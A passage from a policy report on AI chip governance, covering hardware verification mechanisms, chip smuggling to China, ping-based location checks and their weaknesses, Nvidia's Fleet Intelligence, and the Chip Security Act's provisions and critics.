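| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, attestation with commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip operation counts, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
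| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | On-chip networking limits, training runs that several parties must approve |

Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least ready. Most mechanisms that governments could use today rely on a cooperative company or a domestic regulator with legal powers. For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international rules.

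The ratings summarise other people's research, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The rating for confidential computing on AI chips, "requires R&D", relies partly on the outdated single-chip limit. It is still reasonable for a treaty, because protecting a whole rack from eavesdropping software doesn't protect it from an owner who can physically attack it in a laboratory.

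CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another four years for the new chips to become common enough. If the companies began in December 2026, governments could start relying on the features sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range in a different way. They allowed one to four years to add the features to all leading designs, then used Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales to estimate that a new generation of chips makes the old one useless for frontier development within 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, the two steps take 3.7 to 7.9 years, which means finishing between 2030 and 2034 with the same starting date. Replacement would take longer if sales grew more slowly, since older chips would then remain a larger share of the total.

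These estimates are for new chip designs. Firmware licences and attestation could arrive much sooner, but with weaker security. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, and only firmware, software or add-on hardware could now realistically meet that date.

### Who controls the off-switch

A feature that lets a regulator remotely disable smuggled chips could also let a government disable an ally's chips. Whoever held the only licensing key could threaten, during a trade dispute, to disable chips used by another country's hospitals, banks or armed forces. Buyers elsewhere would have good reason to fear this, because chip production is concentrated in a few countries under strong American influence. Ansari describes the main objection to remote disabling as political and expects many states to find such a feature unacceptable.

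The key would also be a target for criminals and enemy states. A thief could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences should last for several days, with satellite links or even couriers available if the network fails.

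*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main proposed safeguard is sharing control among governments. A licence could require signatures from all members of a group, most of them, or any one of them.

The choice of voting rule matters a great deal, because chips with expiring licences stop when too few governments sign. Suppose five governments each hold a key:

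| Signatures needed | Refusals that would stop the chips | Governments that could together license a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If every government had to approve a license, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, no government could cause a shutdown alone, but any of them could license its own forbidden training run. A majority rule limits both dangers, but it would reassure a country only if that country trusted the majority. China might not trust a group in which the United States and its allies held three of the five keys.

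Governments could also vary the rules by activity. Ordinary work could continue without a licence, while a very large training run would need several signatures. If signatories refused, they would block new frontier models without disrupting hospitals and banks. The FlexHEG designers describe a similar safeguard, a basic set of permitted uses that no later update could remove. They concede that such permanent limits would be difficult to build and that the people who control the rules might not agree to them.

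A more cautious design leaves out enforcement. If the guarantee processor only signs records and nobody can force the owner to install an update, no foreign government can use it to stop the chip. A verifier could decline to trust records from outdated firmware, but the chip would keep running. Governments would have to respond to violations with sanctions or other penalties, as they do under most treaties. This design would not help against smugglers, who have no reason to submit records, but it could be enough for two states that want to reassure each other when neither would ever let the other disable its chips.

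## Verifying where exported chips are

Smugglers won't submit location records voluntarily, but honest owners will if the law or their supplier requires it. A regulator that regularly received proof of location for most exported chips could concentrate on those whose owners stopped reporting. Governments could also use this proof to check entries in a chip registry. However, most of the interest in verifying location comes from people who want to enforce US export controls.

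### The routes to China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

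These rules are hard to enforce because a chip's designer often doesn't know who ends up with it. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that most US-designed AI chips sold abroad come from factories outside the United States, where US police can't easily act. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale.

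Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced three such routes for the nonprofit C4ADS, using Chinese government records, trade data and company registers:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers.
- Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
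- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained roughly 440 chips, so the first two routes account for about 500 in all. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips named in the available documents. The Megaspeed finding involves far more hardware but is weaker evidence, because opaque ownership doesn't show that any chips went to China.

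### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 for the same years is probably a rounded version of this estimate. Epoch AI's better-known median of 660,000 counts the same chips in H100-equivalents and is higher because many of them were faster than an H100.

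Epoch AI reached its total in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips. Two cases make up more than 80% of these. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 80,000 chips. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

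To estimate the total number of smuggled chips from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. Its median guess was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the 157,000 chips in known cases would imply a total of about 630,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.6 million at 10%, or 200,000 at 80%. Epoch AI also discounts the allegations in its model, because courts have yet to rule on many of them and some of the chips may not have reached China.

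The other way is to multiply the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. This gives a similar total, but it relies on key assumptions from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Because the two organisations' estimates share these assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

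Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but at $30,000 per chip the gap would equal about 100,000 chips. All this evidence makes it unlikely that the scale of smuggling is trivial, though nobody can say whether the total is nearer 200,000 chips or a million.

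Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

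To catch smugglers, BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which quotes Reuters. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but investigators have to choose the right shipment in advance, and it is useless once someone finds it.

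### How a ping limits a chip's location

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. Ping-based location verification uses this delay to work out the greatest distance at which a chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined the idea in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A later technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns it into a procedure:

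1. The verifier rents servers at known places, called landmarks. They ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
2. The chip's owner lets the landmarks' messages through the data centre's firewall.
3. A landmark starts a timer and sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key, as it does in attestation, and sends it back.
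4. The landmark stops the timer. It repeats the exchange about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only lengthen the trip.
5. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines their results.
6. The verifier repeats the whole process over hours or days, and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

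The maximum distance in the fifth step comes from a simple formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 100 km to the limit.

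One landmark therefore places the chip somewhere inside a circle. If a second landmark, 1,500 km from the first, gets its reply in 7 milliseconds, the chip must be within 700 km of it and 1,000 km of the first. This leaves a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 780 km long. A third landmark off to one side could shorten that area.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look nearer, because the replies can't travel any faster. Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 km apart, so if a chip has been secretly moved to Shanghai, the round trip over fibre from a landmark in Singapore takes at least 38 milliseconds. Sending the traffic through a private network or a relay in Singapore doesn't get around this minimum, since the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back.

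An honest owner has an easier task. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 19 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The limit is tighter near a border, so a chip 100 km from the border would have to answer a nearby landmark within one millisecond, including the time it takes to sign the reply.

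Pings can show that a chip is where it is allowed to be, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is somewhere else. The network may be congested, or an internet provider may send domestic traffic through another country.

### Ways to fake a location

The 200,000 km/s in the formula is a physical limit for fibre, but ordinary internet traffic covers distance more slowly. Using only that limit would give circles too large to be useful near borders. The technical outline therefore proposes a tighter limit based on the landmarks' own measurements, set so that about 95% of those measurements fall within it.

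The tighter limit is easier to beat. Suppose a reply within 10 milliseconds counts as proof that the chip is within 500 km. A chip on a direct private fibre line could reply in time from up to 1,000 km away. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km/s, so a satellite link could in theory extend this to almost 1,500 km. Brass and Aarne think large-scale evasion would be impractical for most non-state attackers, especially if governments also kept a chip registry.

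Copying the chip's key may be a cheaper attack. The timing shows only where the key is, and a copied key can be somewhere other than the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave the key on an inexpensive computer in Singapore and send the chip to China.

Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware. Their prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were too small to show that it could distinguish millions of nearly identical chips.

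The server's main processor is another weak point. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so this processor passes messages between the chip and the landmark. If it could also sign the messages, it could stay in a permitted country and respond on behalf of a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

### Why not use GPS?

Phones find their position by satellite or from nearby transmitters, with far better precision than pings offer. Brass and Aarne compared the three approaches:

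| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The device works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3–100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, which may also not reach the inside of a data centre |
| Nearby transmitters | The device reports which phone masts or wifi routers it detects | 50–500 m | The infrastructure is insecure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
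| Pings | Servers time the device's replies | 10–1,000 km | It needs a large network of well-placed, secure servers |

Brass and Aarne chose pings because smugglers have a strong motive to lie about a chip's position, so resistance to fraud matters more than precision. They thought a check that a chip is outside China, which requires only rough accuracy, was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Finding a chip with no prior idea of its location still had several unsolved problems.

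That second task matters more for monitoring clusters. Brass and Aarne suggested that a regulator who could locate chips might notice many of them running in one region, and so discover a cluster above a reporting threshold. But according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so pings can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A regulator could learn that 100,000 chips were operating around one city without knowing whether they formed one cluster or several.

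### What CSET found

In October 2026, Feldgoise discussed a CSET study that he had written with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, *Tracking AI Chips*. They reviewed five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. For example, Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage.

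To compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

If exporters have sent a million chips to 1,000 foreign sites and a visit to one site costs $5,000, one round of inspections costs $5 million, and a chip could disappear the day after the inspector leaves. A network of landmark servers, by contrast, can ping every chip daily, and its cost depends mostly on the number of servers, not the number of chips.

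No combination of assumptions that CSET tried reversed the ranking. But the ranking comes from a model, and a cheap way to copy keys would presumably reverse it, because pings would then detect few smuggled chips no matter how much was spent on them. Counting detected chips also leaves out the main strength of inspections, which is that an inspector can open a server, read serial numbers and question staff to confirm what a failed ping only suggests.

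CSET therefore recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise and his co-authors would at first let companies use any method that met the four criteria. Avellar suggests a similar approach, with pings used first and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

### What happens after a chip goes silent

A smuggler's simplest option is to disconnect the chip from the landmarks, rather than fake a reply, and use it in China anyway, since the check does not by itself stop the chip from working. The regulator would then know which chip had stopped reporting and, with a registry, who had bought it.

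Chips that haven't been smuggled will sometimes miss checks too, because of faults, repairs or network changes. If a million chips report weekly and 0.5% miss a check for these reasons, BIS will have 5,000 chips to ask about every week, far more than its staff could visit. But smugglers move whole servers, so if several hundred of one buyer's chips stopped reporting together, they would stand out from scattered breakdowns.

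Even this crude sorting would be an improvement. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas. He explained that location checks would let the agency set aside chips that very probably had not been smuggled.

Location checks would reveal smuggling only after the chips had gone, so they would do more to stop a smuggling ring's later shipments than its first. Avellar points out that pings give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips are not switched on. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China between April and May 2025. If buyers had to connect new chips within 30 days, a scheme on that scale could move about $250 million of hardware before the first deadline passed.

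### What the system would cost

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is less than a dollar per chip, while a single chip can cost more than $30,000.

The estimate is plausible for a small network that checks only whether chips are outside China. The chips already have most of the features they need, and the verifier can rent servers from cloud providers. A more precise network would cost more. One experiment cited in the technical outline used 450 landmarks and had an error of around 100 km in the United States. If each landmark cost $100 a month to rent, the rent alone would use up the $1 million in less than two years.

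CSET's results neither confirm nor contradict the figure, because Brass and Aarne estimated a budget for building and running the system, whereas CSET calculated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. A full budget would also have to include items that a software-only estimate can easily leave out, such as a registry, the time chip owners spend changing their firewalls, and investigators to follow up alarms. The White House requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

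The system would be affordable even if Brass and Aarne's estimate were a hundred times too low. For a million chips, it would then cost $100 per chip, or about 0.3% of the price of an H100. A shortage of people to investigate what the system finds is a bigger constraint than money.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do part of this job. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

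According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses server-reported data and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorised sites. This weakens any claim that location checks on AI chips are technically infeasible, but the tool's coverage is still small. Megaspeed alone imported more GPUs than the tool covers worldwide.

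The choice of neoclouds makes sense because it addresses one of the two likely routes for large-scale smuggling that CNAS described. In that route, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip designers, and re-export some of the chips. In the other, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them to China. Nvidia's requirement would not apply to a shell company that claimed to be, say, a software firm buying servers for its own use.

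The tool also works best on new chips. Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, Voltgrid News reports. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that around 70% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were older models, such as the H100. Without attestation, a verifier has much less protection against a customer who alters the software or fakes its reports.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers, what happens to a customer that refuses, or whether BIS will receive the data outside an audit. A front company that has to produce its records only when an auditor asks could move chips in the meantime. Nvidia also says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and its count at Megaspeed shows that such visits can expose a large discrepancy.

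### Location does not reveal use

A chip can be at the location on its export licence and still do work that the controls aim to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, where a ping would give the same result whether the chip was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

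A Chinese developer can therefore use restricted chips without smuggling any, by renting them in a country such as Malaysia. Epoch AI leaves this rented computing out of its smuggling estimates. As of April 2026, renting was generally legal, subject to restrictions on how customers used the chips and to checks against sanctions lists. The Commerce Department has since introduced rules on remote access, which Martin reports are aimed particularly at Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia says it will apply the rules worldwide.

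Location checks can't enforce those rules, and they may encourage renting. If smuggling becomes riskier while remote access remains easy, a Chinese company has more reason to leave the chips in Malaysia and send its data there. Avellar therefore treats the location of a chip, the identity of its user and the purpose of its work as three separate things to verify. Exporters could verify the user through know-your-customer checks, and the purpose by comparing what the customer says it will do with its actual business.

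## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over it

Nvidia set the Fleet Intelligence requirement itself, so the company can weaken or drop it. The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on exported AI chips. Lawmakers have revised the bill repeatedly since 2025, giving the Commerce Department more time and discretion.

### How the bill changed

As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a revised version that allowed up to a year and let Commerce choose among several kinds of check, some of which don't involve the chip. The committee's text told Commerce to require checks "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

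In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the one-year deadline but replaces "maximum extent practicable" with a weaker standard. Commerce would have to require checks only so far as they matched its own earlier recommendations to Congress, so it could secure a lenient rule by recommending one. This is a realistic concern because the Trump administration has been loosening some chip controls. For example, it decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

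Supporters chose the defence bill because it almost always becomes law. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia testified to the committee about smuggling the same day.

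Negotiators from both chambers released their agreed text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains three chip measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The chip-tracking measure would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling.
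- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the package would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which location checks can't prevent.

When the text came out, neither chamber of Congress had voted on the Chip Security Act, but the House could vote that same week.

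Shepardson and Freifeld say the measures gained momentum because of revelations that Huang had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore importer of Nvidia hardware. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The revelations provide no evidence about whether location checks work.

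### What exporters would have to do

Huizenga's amendment details how a tracking duty could work, but the negotiators may have changed some of its terms in the December text.

The Chip Security Act covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, along with close equivalents, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It does not cover gaming cards, ordinary processors or network switches. Consumer hardware would stay exempt however fast it became, which is a partial answer to the objection on the blog Marginal Revolution that chip rules would grow into surveillance of all computers.

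The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States. The duty would probably also not apply to a chip that reached Malaysia before the rule took effect and stayed with the same user, though Commerce could still verify the chip's location and owner.

An exporter would have to secure each covered chip with a "chip security mechanism". Despite the name, this need not be a feature of the chip. The definition includes:

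- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another organisation Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip
- ping-based location verification
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they involve no signature from the chip. To use this option, a US company would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

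Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia might only have to file statements, while a locally owned competitor would have to answer pings. This would apply the strictest checks to the buyers most likely to be fronts for smugglers. It would also give American cloud companies an advantage over foreign ones that had done nothing wrong.

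### Reports, records and deadlines

Commerce can decide whether to make companies report missing chips. Its final rule "may" require them to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. That delay would prevent many false alarms from ordinary faults but also give smugglers more time. If the final rule left out the reporting requirement, it would not oblige companies to tell BIS about failed checks.

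Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. This would be a chip registry like the one Nick Marsh proposed, but without chips in the United States. It may be more useful for monitoring clusters than the location checks, because it would show which users had accumulated large numbers of chips.

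A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties as for other export-control violations. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found that the checks unduly burdened US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

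The table shows the latest date for each step if the president signed the June wording into law on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which checks it plans to require | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule takes effect | 1 year | December 31, 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first review of stronger features | 2 years | December 31, 2028 |
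| Commerce can require those features | 2 years after the review | December 31, 2030 |

The original 180-day deadline would have fallen at the end of June 2027, six months before the final rule. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 averages about 117,000 chips every six months. At that rate, a similar number could be smuggled during the extra six months, though no check would have stopped all of them.

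### Kill switches and later additions

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing disables a chip that leaves a permitted area. Under the June amendment, nothing in the law "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require either, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Commerce also would not have to require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware.

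This wording doesn't order a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly prevent Commerce from requiring one. Elsewhere, the amendment directs Commerce to study methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips and allows it to make stronger features compulsory. An expiring licence is arguably such a method. Congress could rule out kill switches by writing that Commerce may not require them.

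The same study could cover workload verification, which means checking what a chip is being used for. The amendment doesn't name it, but Commerce may examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Studying workload verification could connect export enforcement with the wider aim of monitoring AI training. However, Commerce doesn't have to study it, and any resulting rules would still not apply to the American clusters where developers train many of the leading models.

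### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Lawmakers had said since the bill's introduction that the technology existed.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia had privately agreed with lawmakers that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster said Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this account and did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

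Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has described the conversations. Nvidia's announcement of its Fleet Intelligence requirement eighteen days after the interview is better evidence, since the company could hardly require customers to use something infeasible.

The trade association's objection that the technology is "untested" is still partly valid. Software can already report where honest customers keep their chips, but nobody has shown publicly how well location checks work against a smuggler with physical access to the hardware and millions of dollars at stake. The bill's drafters avoided part of this problem by limiting the first rule to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. Companies would not have to invent anything, but BIS might have to accept checks that a determined smuggler could defeat.

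### Could the checks make chips less secure?

Nvidia has argued publicly since 2025 that hackers could exploit backdoors and kill switches in chips. This is a strong objection to remote disabling, which depends on a key that someone could steal.

The security concern applies less to pings, because the software doesn't need to read customers' data or accept a command to stop the chip. But data centres would still have to let outside messages through their firewalls, and one flaw in a program that runs on a million chips would expose all their owners. Publishing the code and keeping it separate from customers' work would reduce the risk. Audits and company statements would avoid that risk, but they would create sensitive records that hackers could steal.

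The timing of the studies in the June amendment makes the objection harder to dismiss. Commerce must analyse whether security features introduce new vulnerabilities and estimate the cost of defeating those features on a large scale, but only in reviews that begin up to two years after enactment. The first compulsory checks would take effect a year earlier. Commerce must consult cybersecurity experts before then, and it could easily do both analyses earlier.

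### Lost sales and foreign distrust

Some foreign buyers may not want chips that report their location to an American agency. If they bought from Huawei instead, American companies would lose revenue and the United States would lose influence over who gets AI chips.

The threat is limited for now because buyers have few alternatives. Huawei's Ascend chips made up only about 6% of the AI chips of 2025. The direct cost is also unlikely to put buyers off, since a location system a hundred times as expensive as Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated would add only about 0.3% to the price of an H100. The amendment could also benefit exporters, because it asks Commerce to consider allowing sales to more countries if the chips have security mechanisms. Buyers in countries that now struggle to get licences could be better off with a chip that has location checks than with none.

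These replies are less convincing over the long term. Buyers who resent the checks can keep using American chips while helping to fund an alternative. To address this, the amendment requires Commerce to assess foreign chips every year, and the waiver becomes relevant once those chips are available in sufficient volume. But by then, removing the checks might not restore the buyers' trust.

### China and the fear of backdoors

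In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chinese embassy in Washington has since objected to the three export bills on broader grounds. Chow reports that in July 2026 embassy spokesperson Liu Chang warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and told the United States to stop politicising trade.

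The bill's tracking requirement applies to exports to any foreign country, so as worded in June it would also cover H200s that Washington had approved for sale to China. A Chinese company buying them legally would have to admit auditors, rely on another organisation that Commerce trusted or run American location software, and it might reasonably refuse all three. Supporters of the bill can answer that China has no right to veto measures against smuggling to China, but this does little to address the objections of legal buyers.

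The suspicion is also hard to disprove. Publishing the location software would let Chinese engineers confirm that it did nothing else, but not that the chip itself had no hidden function. The vague clause on kill switches adds to the suspicion, because China can point out that American law would not rule one out. Anyone who hopes to use chip features in a future agreement with China has a reason to want that clause tightened, even if they think the current fears are exaggerated.

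### Surveillance

Location data reveal less than critics might assume. A ping shows only a chip's rough position and nothing about the model or data on it. A data centre's operator has usually already told its government and electricity supplier where the building is.

The record of users is more intrusive. The amendment does not define "end-user", so it is unclear whether a cloud company would have to name the customers who rent its chips. If so, BIS could learn which foreign businesses, universities and ministries were using AI on a large scale. The amendment calls on Commerce to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict data transfers, but its firmest confidentiality requirement applies only to the stronger features that might follow later. Limiting how long BIS could keep the records, and which other agencies could see them, would weaken enforcement only slightly.

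### Critics who want a stricter law

Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, criticises the bill as too weak. She objects that audits need only be "periodic", and wants visits to be random or at very short notice so that owners can't prepare for them.

She is right about the weakness, and the June amendment keeps the word "periodic." But periodic visits can still be unannounced, so Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations by requiring exporters to make their customers accept them without notice. Checking serial numbers would also help, because a smuggler would then have to bring back the original chips instead of borrowing similar ones.

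Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too long, which she assumes is due to industry pressure. She notes that they are maximums and urges people to press Commerce to act sooner. Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, makes that request reasonable for its newer chips. But the tool has no attestation for older chips such as the H100, so Commerce might need most of the year to find a check for them that owners can't easily fake.

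The choice of method is a bigger weakness than either of these. The amendment allows physical inspections and pings, the two methods that met CSET's criteria, but Commerce could satisfy it largely with company statements. That would add paperwork for honest exporters without stopping dishonest ones from making false statements. The penalties for lying would deter an American cloud company with a reputation and assets to lose, but not a shell company, so the amendment's effectiveness depends heavily on whether Commerce denies this option to companies it knows little about.

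### What a trial could settle

A trial could answer most of the technical questions before the final rule. If Commerce and several chipmakers checked 10,000 chips at 20 foreign sites every week for three months, they would run 130,000 checks. A 0.5% rate of innocent failures would give investigators 650 cases to examine, enough to learn what usually causes them and how long repairs take.

The organisers could also hire a team to try to cheat the checks by moving some servers to another country, copying keys and faking replies. If the checks caught all of 60 moved servers, the organisers could be 95% confident that the checks would miss fewer than about 5% of similar attempts. The cost of the team's best method would matter even more. An attack that cost $10,000 per chip would consume much of a smuggler's profit, while one that cost $50 would make the checks almost worthless. Other hackers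 could try to break into the data centres through the location software, which would test the cybersecurity objection directly.

Lost sales are harder to study in a trial because volunteers have already accepted the checks. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies may provide better evidence if some of them reduce their orders after it starts. But a chip shortage could hide the effect, since other buyers would take the chips those companies gave up.

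A trial cannot determine how much inconvenience to honest buyers is justified to reduce smuggling, or whether an American agency should know where other countries keep their computers. It also would not resolve the disagreement over export controls themselves. People who think the controls only push China to build its own chips would not see more accurate enforcement as an improvement. An ally's government might accept every result of the trial and still refuse the checks because it doesn't want another country to have such authority over its computers.

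## Public money for chip security

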